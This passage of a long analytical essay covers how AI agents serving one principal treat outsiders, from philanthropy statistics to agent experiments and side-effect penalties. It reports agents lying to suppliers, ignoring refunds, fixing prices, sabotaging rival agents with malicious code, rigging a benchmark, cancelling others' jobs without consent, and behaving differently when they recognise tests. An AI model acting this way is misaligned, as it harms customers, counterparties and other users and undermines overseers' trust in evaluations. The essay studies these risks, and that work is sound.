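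This is right, but it counts against relying on wealth without concern, and the better versions of the cheap-generosity argument assume some concern. Yudkowsky also points out that if Arnault threw $77 at random things until his money ran out, he would still miss almost everything he could have spent it on. A generous principal might likewise spend his money on an opera house, a breed of dog or the town where he grew up. Amodei's pledge is to the less fortunate in general, so a particular person gets a moon only if somebody chooses to help them.

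Christiano's point about tiny preferences, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, applies to unkind wishes too. Some people enjoy having others at their mercy, and great wealth makes that easier to afford. Suppose a hundred principals divide the world between them, and 95 look after the outsiders on their territory while five like to dominate theirs. The average outsider might do very well, but one in twenty would be trapped unless the kind principals offered to take them in and the others let them leave.

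Barnett makes the less sinister prediction that people with aligned AI will mostly spend the proceeds on themselves, their families and their friends. He points out that American households put only about 3% of their 2019 spending into gifts and charity. (The official category also includes alimony and child support, so the true figure for charity is lower.) He adds that we are many times richer than our ancestors but have not become selfless. Customers will also want an AI that works for them rather than for humanity, just as an employer wants a worker who does the job they are paid for.

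One critic answered that selfish wants would be easy to satisfy in a very rich world, leaving the rest for moral causes, as in the last row of the table. Barnett doubts that selfish wants have a limit. Even if he is right, 3% of a vast economy is a great deal of money, so everyone could still be comfortable. His prediction is more worrying when helping outsiders means giving up something the principals want. A principal might pay for everyone's food and still refuse to give up the one valley where he wants to build, much as people who dislike cruelty to animals still eat meat.

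### Many principals who each care a little

A linear principal who gives outsiders a weight of 0.01 donates nothing on his own, but he might vote for a tax. Suppose a thousand such principals care about the same outsiders, and each gives up one unit. Each loses 1, but the outsiders gain 1,000, which is worth 10 to him. Each is better off by his own standards, provided the others contribute too. This works whenever there are more than 100 principals, because at exactly 100 the outsiders' gain is worth 1 to each principal, the same as he gives up.

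Forethought calls something that many people want for moral reasons a *moral public good*, a term it takes from Christiano. In its example, there is $100 trillion to spend, and people value their private projects five billion times as much as a good that everybody shares. A single ruler would spend nothing on the shared good, and neither would ten billion people with equal shares of the money if each decided alone. If they could bind one another to contribute, they would spend $99 trillion on it.

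Outsiders may be safer if power is spread among many principals, but only if those principals can make one another pay to protect outsiders, since each would prefer to leave that to the others. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails as soon as one person refuses. If 90% is enough, each person hopes to be in the other 10%. Forethought found no voluntary scheme that reliably solves this, and notes that taxation is the method that has worked on a large scale.

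The result also depends on people's preferences. If people give a fixed share regardless of what it achieves, binding one another to give does not increase the total. If their selfish wants are limited, a single ruler may even give more to the shared good than a large group would, because only one person's wants have to be met first.

A majority also won't necessarily choose to help outsiders. A nationalist who values national benefit 100 times as much as benefit to the world would rather pool money with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people everywhere. Forethought also worries that people might work together to punish wrongdoers too harshly, or to turn huge areas into nature reserves, which could harm anyone already living there.

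### What people give now

Americans gave about $592 billion to charity in 2024, according to the annual report *Giving USA*. This was about 2% of GDP, a share that has barely changed for decades while the country has grown much richer. About 6% of the money, or roughly 0.12% of GDP, went to international causes.

Rich countries' governments gave about $212 billion in foreign aid in 2024, or 0.33% of their combined national income, according to the OECD's preliminary figures. In the early 1960s, when they were far poorer, they gave around 0.5%. Donors spent about an eighth of the 2024 money on refugees in their own countries. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the UN's target of 0.7%.

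Private giving by the very rich follows a similar pattern, with more variation. In 2010, 57 American billionaires or couples promised to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found in 2025 that the 32 who were still billionaires had almost quadrupled their combined wealth, and that only one living couple had kept the promise so far. The rest still have time, and Bill Gates, who co-founded the scheme, announced that year that he would give away virtually all his wealth by 2045.

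These figures suggest that people don't have to be monsters to let others go without. Paul Niehaus and colleagues estimated in 2025 that cash payments could nearly end extreme poverty for about 0.3% of world output a year. That is close to the 0.2% that a comfortable income for everyone would cost in the thousandfold economy, but so far nobody has paid the 0.3%. Most people who have escaped extreme poverty did so because their own countries grew richer.

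But the figures are also far above zero. If the economy grew a millionfold, the same income for everyone would cost about 0.0002% of output, and Americans already give 600 times that share to international causes alone. Giving a small share of output therefore seems much more likely to be enough in a vastly richer future than in the decades before it, when helping would still cost about as much as it does now.

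It is hard to know how well today's giving predicts what very powerful people would do. A principal with a galaxy would hardly miss what he gave away, which might make him more generous than anyone alive. But people also give because their neighbours, church or voters expect it, and governments use aid to buy influence. Someone who no longer needed anybody's goodwill would give only out of concern for others, and nobody has measured that concern separately from the other motives.

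### Being kept and having a say

Even a generous principal decides what counts as helping outsiders. Soares argued this in reply to Christiano, saying that there are many ways to care about weaker creatures and that most of them would not give us what we want. He suspects that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would want to teach it about friendship rather than simply grant its wishes.

Shulman and Bostrom find it fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well, but harder to see how to stop one side from overriding the other's interests once the weaker side can no longer defend the bargain. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and would build successors that want the same. In defence of special protection for humans, they point out that people already accept the expense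 of protecting the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The elderly can vote, but white rhinos depend on human concern. Although many people sincerely care about them, by 2018 only two northern white rhinos were left, both female and living under armed guard in Kenya.

People with a say in government also seem to receive much more of its spending. OECD governments spend about 21% of GDP on pensions, health care and other support, nearly all of it for their own residents. That is more than 60 times the share of income that rich donor countries give in aid. The comparison is not quite fair, because residents fund much of this support through their taxes and expect to need it themselves. But residents can also vote out a government that takes it away, whereas people abroad who depended on the main US aid agency's clinics had no vote when the United States closed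 the agency in 2025.

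## What agents that each serve one party do to others in experiments

People's generosity is only an indirect guide to how their agents will treat outsiders. Researchers have begun to test the agents themselves by giving them businesses to run, prices to negotiate and computers to share. In these tests an agent can neglect the other party out of mere indifference, for example by leaving a fair complaint unanswered. It can also direct active harm at them, through lies or through sabotage, such as breaking something they are using.

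### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when they work alone for long periods, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an AI model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and receives refund requests from customers. Its score is the money in its account at the end. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, but do not ask it to lie.

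Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on three models that were new in September 2026. Each model ran the business alone six times, and the three then competed in four arena games. The table also includes results for Claude Opus 5 from an earlier round of tests, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes.

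| Model | Average balance, alone | What it kept from others | Lies | Price-fixing in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Goods that nobody had charged it for | To suppliers | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Nearly all refunds | To suppliers | In all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Most refunds, and duplicate shipments | To suppliers and rivals | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refunds | To suppliers | Rejected about 30 times |

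Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to talk its supplier down to $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and sent the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's price list. This conduct fell short of Anthropic's own constitution, under which Claude should be honest with the other side in a negotiation.

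Opus 5.5's lie about sodas saved it about a quarter of the price. But GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable model in the comparison, made $15,515 and never lied. Astra might have made even more by lying, so its result doesn't show that honesty is the most profitable strategy.

The harm to customers was mostly neglect. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded them a total of $8.54 over six arena games. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, refunded $655 and still came first. Opus 5 once decided not to answer refund emails because it saw no clear penalty and would save money and effort, which is how an indifferent agent would reason. The designers had also made sure there was no penalty, since problems that models reported to the "management" address always got the same automatic reply and never led to any action.

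In those games, each model's goal was to make more money than the others. The models could email one another, and they used email to fix prices. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors anyway. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke one.

In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Сизов (2026) reports that the models were all paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.

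Sol deceived its rivals, but its customers paid a cent less as a result, and they would have done even better if nobody had made a deal. Agents that keep their agreements with each other can therefore be worse for all their customers, so the number of broken truces is a poor measure of how much outsiders as a whole lose.

Behaviour has not steadily improved or worsened from one model to the next. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. The next model, Claude Fable 5, lost much of this improvement. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it invented a lower quote from a competing distributor and planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock.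 It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. OpenAI's models got worse. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded every customer, though it joined cartels, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

The instruction to do whatever it takes probably explains part of this behaviour, and a company that gave a real agent that instruction would deserve some of the blame. But the instruction can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did not lie to suppliers in the same test. The differences between models must come largely from how their developers trained them.

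### Training on what wins

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou studied the effects of training by having two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the customers, voters and users, and chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the two writing models on this feedback to produce what the audience preferred.

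The trained models became slightly more successful and considerably less honest, even though their instructions were to be truthful and stick to the facts they had. In the results El and Zou highlight, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

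These are relative increases, so even the 188.6% rise could describe behaviour that remained rare. Lying would also be less profitable in a real shop, where customers could inspect the product, return it or warn their friends, which the simulated customers could not do. Still, the experiment shows a way for an agent to become deceptive without anyone wanting it to. A company would be doing much the same thing if it repeatedly trained its sales agent on the conversations that ended in a sale, even if it had sincerely told the agent not to lie.

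### Stronger and weaker negotiators

An agent can also leave the other side worse off just by bargaining better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over consumer products. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Different models got substantially different deals for the people they represented. Some agents also hurt their own side, for example by spending more than the buyer's budget or selling below cost.

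In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast response helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as a high-quality one. A business whose agent replied a little late could lose the sale even if its offer suited the customer better.

Anthropic tried something similar with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026), letting Claude agents buy and sell its employees' belongings. People whose agent ran on the stronger of two models got better deals on average, and those with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. People who do not know they are getting worse deals have no reason to complain or to pay for a better agent. Little was at stake in this experiment, though, because the belongings were mostly cheap and the traders were colleagues.

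These losses come from differences in the agents' ability and can happen without any lying, so a rule against deception would not prevent them. Giving everybody a loyal agent would not make bargaining fair unless the agents were also about equally capable.

### Sabotage

The clearest sabotage occurred in a test where nobody's profit was at stake. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same model four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Only one could achieve its goal, and at first the agents did not know about one another.

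Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to fight them. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its own program report the wrong language so that a rival's watchdog would leave it alone. The agents did all this without being instructed to, when something got in the way of their tasks.

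How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others simply had different instructions. They then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

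In some runs, however, a Mythos agent locked the others out and only later restored their access. A more capable agent can win faster, and the losers then depend on it to reverse its decision. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a speed contest between the three programs. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, while taking care not to be caught. The others accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions. This was better than malware, but the three users probably would not all have been happy with it.

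### When everyone has a loyal agent

An obvious remedy is to give the outsiders their own agents. If the waterworks had had a purchasing agent as good as the pool-supply company's, it could have bought its chlorine in February too. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) examines what this remedy can achieve.

In a *delegation game*, each principal hands all decisions to one agent, and what happens to each principal depends on what all the agents do. An agent is perfectly aligned if it ranks every outcome, and every gamble between outcomes, exactly as its principal does. It is perfectly capable if it always makes the best possible response to what the other agents are doing. A group of agents that are both perfectly aligned and perfectly capable may still serve their principals poorly.

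Suppose two farms draw water from the same aquifer, and each has an agent that decides whether to save water or pump as much as it can. The payoffs are as follows, with farm A's first:

| | B saves | B pumps |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves** | 100, 100 | 0, 101 |
| **A pumps** | 101, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each farm gets more by pumping, whatever the other does, so a loyal and competent agent should pump. Both agents do, and the farms get 1 each when they could have had 100. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, as is Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AIs.

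Lemma 2 in Sourbut and colleagues' paper says how bad this can get. Let $w$ be the average payoff the principals actually receive and $w_\star$ the highest average they could have had. Let $w_+$ be the average if everybody could somehow get their own favourite outcome at once, and $w_-$ the average if everybody got their own worst. Then for any positive number $x$, however small, there is a game with two agents and two actions in which both agents are perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, only one outcome is stable, and in that outcome

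$$\frac{w_\star - w}{w_+ - w_-} = 1 - x$$

An outcome is *stable* (a Nash equilibrium) if neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The left-hand side is the principals' loss as a share of the range from worst to best. With the two farms, it is $(100 - 1)/(101 - 0)$, or 98%. The farms end up closer to the worst possible result as the advantage from pumping shrinks. If that advantage were 0.1 instead of 1, the payoffs would be 100.1, 100, 0.1 and 0, and the loss would be 99.8%.

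The lemma proves that such games exist, not that they are common. When Sourbut and colleagues generated games at random, the principals generally did better as their agents became more aligned and more capable. They also did better when the agents wanted similar things and were good at cooperating. An agent's loyalty helps its principal, but the agents also need some means of cooperating with each other.

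Agents with similar interests can also undercut each other, as the economist Kaushik Basu's traveller's dilemma illustrates. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Both would be happy with 100 each, and their interests nearly coincide. But if one names 100, the other can get 101 by naming 99. The first then does better with 98, and so on down to 2 each, the only stable outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol began the same kind of descent when it moved from $2.15 to $2.14.

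Sourbut and colleagues remark that an agent in a true prisoner's dilemma can do no better than defect, so the agents need a way to avoid being in one. If the farms signed a contract that made either one pay 5 for pumping, each would do better by saving, whatever the other did. Binding promises, shared rules and institutions can all have this effect. Perfectly loyal and perfectly cooperative agents would reach an outcome where no principal could gain without another losing, though it might still favour some principals heavily over others.

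Cooperation between agents can also hurt people whom no agent represents. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where each had the same costs and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public price list to match one another's prices to the penny. This coordination let the sellers escape a prisoner's dilemma at the buyers' expense.

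### One agent for all or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether separate agents, each loyal to one user, serve a group as well as a single shared agent. They built 77 scenarios in which several users want something from the same limited resource. In each, they compared a coordinator, one agent that serves everybody, with a team in which each user had their own agent. In most teams, the agents could message one another.

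In 25 of the scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget overnight. In one, four people submit jobs that need 288 million tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs her results for an executive launch review on Monday. Viktor wants his for a paper, though his later results would add less than the first few. Omar's jobs are routine, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. A sensible group would give tokens to Nadia and Viktor first. None of the four asks an agent to gain by making the others worse off.

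The table gives the average results for two Claude models. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value, and the third is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| What the users share | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
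| Deadline for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Teams whose members could not communicate did worst on the computing budget, with 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

Some agents interfered with other users on the computing cluster, whose rules let anyone cancel anyone's job. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. Another Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

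Not all of this behaviour was selfish. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, presumably because an agent had to stop the less important jobs before they used up the budget. A user whose work was cancelled by a stranger's agent would still have a fair complaint, even if the group as a whole had gained.

Much of the gap came from agents that did nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Larger teams also started later and spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. Each agent could see that the budget would run out, but none was responsible for deciding whose work to run.

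The clinic had a similar problem because its calendar was full. An agent could get an urgent patient seen that day only by moving someone's routine appointment. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day, and Sonnet 5's often offered a waiting list or advice on self-care. These agents left their own patients without urgent care, even if they look considerate towards the patients who already had appointments. When the facts had arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded for 57% of patients and its coordinator for 93%.

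In the last group of scenarios, 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them makes a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the message, but the message had reached its working text by then in only 47% to 67% of cases. In more than half of the Claude episodes, an agent was also dishonest, making a claim about a person that it had no basis for, although Paliskara and colleagues do not show that this caused the failures.

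Most of the fixes were simple. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, and every version of this team did better than the one without a lead. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, the lead also beat the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8, though the comparison is a little unfair because the coordinator was only told to do its best for everyone. At the clinic, telling agents not to brush off urgent patients, to act on what they heard from relatives and to book before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. For group orders, the researchers reran failed episodes. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failures into successes, compared with 46% for rerunning them unchanged.

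So loyal agents can serve a group badly even without any real conflict, and a good procedure can repair much of the damage. But each of these fixes requires someone with authority over the shared resource. A university can appoint a lead for its computing cluster, but nobody has that kind of authority over a region's chlorine.

### Crowding

When many agents compete for the same thing, more sophisticated agents sometimes worsen the outcome. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource, such as charging points for electric cars, that had room for between one and six of them. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If more tried than there was room for, the system overloaded.

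Johnson compared increasingly sophisticated populations of agents. The simplest agents flipped a weighted coin, while the most sophisticated ran on several different language models, learned from experience and in some versions formed groups. The sophisticated populations almost never overloaded the system when it had room for more than about half the agents, but they overloaded it more often than the coin-flippers did when it had less room. With one place for seven agents, the version that formed groups overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds. Seven independent agents that each try one time in seven would overload it in about 26%.

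The agents in this experiment differed in intelligence only in a limited sense. The language models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they only predicted the next number in a sequence. The coin-flippers also had an advantage, because their odds were set to match the resource's capacity, which the other agents never learned. An agent scored a win either for using the resource when there was room or for holding back when the system overloaded. Johnson reports that some agents "profit handsomely" while the system fails, winning 84% of the time, but most of those wins went to agents that correctly stayed away and got nothing.

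The general lesson about scarcity is still plausible, and larger models have shown similar problems. Johnson cites work by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game. Anthropic saw agents flood a shared job queue by checking it 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

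Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, show how similar agents can get stuck making the same bad choice. Every day, 50 agents running on a small GPT model chose between two identical roads, each of which got slower as more agents used it. A daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before. With this message alone, the average journey took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a one-sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that didn't happen, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

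Groups of people who received the same warning continued to split almost evenly between the two roads. When people shared the roads with agents, they increasingly took the empty one. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. Here relying on an agent left its user worse off, while outsiders who decided for themselves had shorter journeys. However, the same model did not get stuck in this way when it was allowed to reason before answering.

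### From simulations to stronger agents

Agents may behave differently in a test because they recognise it as one. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was taking Vending-Bench and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as how the simulation sets demand for each product. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

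*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 34% of runs of a programming test that tempts models to take them. When peralice added a line at the start of the instructions to tell the model that the test measured agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but it suggests that good behaviour in a test will become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere as models get better at recognising tests.

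The bias could also run the other way. A model that believes its suppliers are fictional may see no harm in lying to them, much as an honest person will bluff at poker. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice. The company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, an omission criticized in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

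Success in a simulation may not carry over to real markets either. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI models invent businesses and compete for profit in the real world. Eight of the businesses it displays had made at most four sales each, and all eight were losing money. One of them, which sells funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503.

Simulations are better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it will. GPT-6 Sol's lies show that a leading developer can release an agent that deceives suppliers, even after releasing several that did not. The percentages depend on the prompt, the penalties and the model, and they can change completely within a few months. Failures that come from inattention or poor planning, like most of those in *Worse Together*, will probably become rarer as agents improve. Greater capability will not solve the two farms'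 problem, since Lemma 2 already assumes perfectly capable agents.

A simulated vending machine also offers few opportunities for serious harm. An agent can cheat a supplier out of a few hundred dollars, but it cannot seize the supplier's warehouse or take over the government that would punish it. As with the agent that traded only until seizure became easy enough, good behaviour in these conditions is a poor guide to what an agent would do if it had such opportunities. Researchers can test for the change only by making an agent believe that the opportunity is real, which is getting harder with models trained on the paper describing the test.

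## Ways to make an agent take outsiders into account

If good behaviour in a test doesn't reliably show what an agent would do with real power, outsiders need protection that doesn't rely on testing. Designers can change the agent's goals or restrict its actions, and governments can change the prices outsiders pay and the incomes they receive. The purchasing agent that left a town short of chlorine is a hard case for all these approaches, because it used neither force nor deception.

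### Putting outsiders in the objective

Economists would describe a fully considerate agent as one that maximises a *social welfare function*, which scores every possible outcome by how good it is for society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit describe two familiar kinds. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, while a Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of whoever is worst off.

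Suppose the pool-supply company has 100 units of money and the town has 10, and buying the chlorine would leave them with 104 and 7. If a unit is worth the same to everyone, the total rises from 110 to 111, so a utilitarian agent buys the chlorine. As Korinek and Balwit note, a welfare function like this maximises economic efficiency regardless of who gets what. A Rawlsian agent refuses, because the worse-off party falls from 10 to 7. A utilitarian agent that values each doubling of money equally also refuses, because the town would lose 30% of what it has while the company would gain only 4%.

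All three agents are impartial, yet one of them leaves the town short. So someone has to choose the function, and Korinek and Balwit warn that a bad choice does harm even if the people who made it meant well. Functions of this kind also score an action only by its effects on welfare, so they leave out rights and promises unless the designer can put a number on breaking them.

Leaving the choice to society as a whole is hard because majority preferences can be circular. Suppose three people rank a clinic, a school and a park. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers the school, then the park, then the clinic, and the third prefers the park, then the clinic, then the school. By two votes to one, the clinic beats the school, the school beats the park, and the park beats the clinic. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under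 a few reasonable conditions, no method of combining people's rankings always gives a consistent result unless one person decides everything.

Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a weaker standard. People may agree that A is better than both B and C even if they cannot agree how to rank B against C. These agreed preferences form a *partial ordering*, and an AI system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict it. For example, nearly everyone might agree that drinking water comes before swimming pools, without agreeing on who should pay when chlorine runs short. An agent that respected this agreement would have to make sure the waterworks got enough chlorine, but it could still buy the chlorine first and sell it to the town at double the price.

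The agent's duties depend on how much agreement the designers require and whose agreement counts. If everyone must agree, one objector can release the agent from a duty, so Korinek and Balwit suggest accepting near-universal agreement. Large groups agree on less than small ones do, so an agent that answered to all of humanity would have fewer instructions than one that answered to a village. But the smaller the group, the more people it leaves out. Korinek and Balwit would call a corporation's system socially aligned at the level of the corporation if it served the workers, shareholders and suppliers, a group that doesn't include the town's other residents.

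Society also deliberately leaves some choices open, such as how firms compete. A socially aligned agent that stays within the rules may still bankrupt the shop next door by charging less, or make every bookkeeper in the region redundant. This freedom usually benefits consumers, but people accepted it in an economy where someone who lost one job could usually find another. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that existing norms may not cover the harms that new AI capabilities make possible. In that case, society has to agree on new norms before an agent can follow them.

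An impartial agent would also be hard to sell. In the original example, it would give up $100,000 of its owner's money to spare the town a loss of $300,000, and the owner could switch to an agent that wouldn't. Unless the law required everyone to use impartial agents, loyal ones would probably take over the market.

### Penalising side effects

A designer who doesn't know what outsiders want can still tell an agent to disturb its surroundings as little as possible. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. A robot gets a small penalty for moving a chair, because it can move the chair back, and a larger one for breaking a vase, because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

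The agent needs a baseline to compare the results of its actions with, and the obvious baselines cause problems. If the baseline is how things were at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent has an incentive to take the sushi away because eating it is irreversible.

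The agent could instead compare the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had never acted. But then an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, since that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

Alexander Turner and colleagues use the same comparison in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), but they measure how each action changes what the agent itself could achieve. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent maximises

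$$R(s,a) - \lambda \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Each $Q_i$ measures how well the agent could then pursue some other goal, which the designers may pick at random, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for becoming more capable as well as less capable, which discourages it from gathering power.

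Suppose the purchasing agent can buy 40 drums of chlorine, 10 drums or none, with these invented results:

| Purchase | Profit | Average change in the agent's own abilities | What the town can still do, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 drums | 100 | 35 | 50 |
| 10 drums | 60 | 7.5 | 95 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If $\lambda$ is 2, buying 40 drums scores 100 − 70 = 30 and buying 10 scores 60 − 15 = 45, so the agent buys 10. If $\lambda$ is 1, the scores are 65 and 52.5, so it buys 40. If $\lambda$ is 10, both purchases score below zero, so it buys nothing. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This makes sense when the person adjusting $\lambda$ would suffer from the side effects, but the company would not, so it could keep lowering $\lambda$ until the agent bought all 40 drums.

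Turner's penalty also protects the town only by accident. Buying 40 drums greatly increases what the agent could do with chlorine, so the penalty is large. Blocking a road that only the town used would hardly change the agent's own abilities, so the penalty would be almost zero.

*Be Considerate* (2022), by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, proposes rewarding the agent for what other people could still achieve in the state it leaves behind. The designers must list some likely goals for those people and estimate how probable each one is, but they need not know exactly what people want. They can also count only losses in what people could achieve, so that the agent has no reason to improve people's lives uninvited.

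In the example, if the agent adds the last column to its profit, buying 40 drums scores 150, buying 10 scores 155 and buying none scores 100, so it buys 10. If it weighted that column below about 0.89, it would buy all 40. The designers therefore still have to decide how much outsiders matter, as they did when choosing the weight $w$.

Turner and colleagues later tried their penalty in SafeLife, a more complex simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life, and found that basing the penalty on a single randomly chosen extra goal prevented many side effects. Toryn Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and Sheila McIlraith (2023) drew attention to *epistemic* side effects, changes in what other people know or believe. An agent that leaves a distributor with a false belief causes such a side effect, even if nothing physical has changed.

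In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang and colleagues trained agents to increase one person's control over a simulated environment. The agents sometimes greatly reduced a second person's control. Training them to help both people reduced this problem, but the first person then earned less reward.

None of these penalties does much to prevent harm that comes from many small actions combined. When 1,000 principals together priced outsiders out of a necessity, each purchase alone did almost no harm, so an agent that compared buying with doing nothing would receive almost no penalty.

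The researchers also worked mostly in small simulated worlds, where a computer can estimate what everyone could still do. Such estimates are much harder for an agent that emails real distributors, so developers describe side effects in words instead. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, models should prefer methods that they can easily reverse and that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible.

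### Obeying the law

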